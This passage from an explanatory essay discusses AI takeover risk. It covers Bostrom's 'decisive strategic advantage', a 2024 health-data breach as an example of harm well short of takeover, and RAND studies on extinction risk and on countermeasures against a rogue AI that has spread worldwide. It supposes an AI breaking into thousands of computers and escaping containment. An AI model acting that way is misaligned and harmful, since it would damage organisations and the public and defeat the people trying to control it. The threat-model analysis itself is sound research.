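Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor, whether an AI, a company or a state, overcome all opposition. The actor would have to defeat its rivals or make resistance hopeless, and then prevent them from recovering. An AI that had broken into thousands of computers would still be far from such an advantage if governments could cut off its power.

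The argument from the balance of power mainly concerns whether anyone could gain such an advantage, but serious harm requires much less. In May 2024, the Australian prescription service MediSecure disclosed a cyberattack that had exposed personal and health information about 12.9 million people. The scale of the breach eventually forced the company into administration, a form of insolvency. The attackers could do this harm without defeating the Australian state or even keeping their access to the company's systems. An AI might do similar damage to many organisations before its rivals contained it, even if that took them only a week.

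At the other extreme, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, concluded that it would be immensely difficult for AI to kill everyone, but did not rule it out. Many disasters would fall between the loss of a company and human extinction, and a response too late to save the company could still prevent extinction.

Another RAND paper, Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what governments could do if an uncontrolled AI had already spread around the world. It looks at shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and using specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Vermeer doubts that these measures would work reliably and expects them to carry a serious risk of collateral damage. A long internet shutdown,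 for example, would interrupt payments, hospitals and the communications needed to organise a response. A government might therefore hesitate until it was certain of the danger, and by then the measure might no longer be enough.
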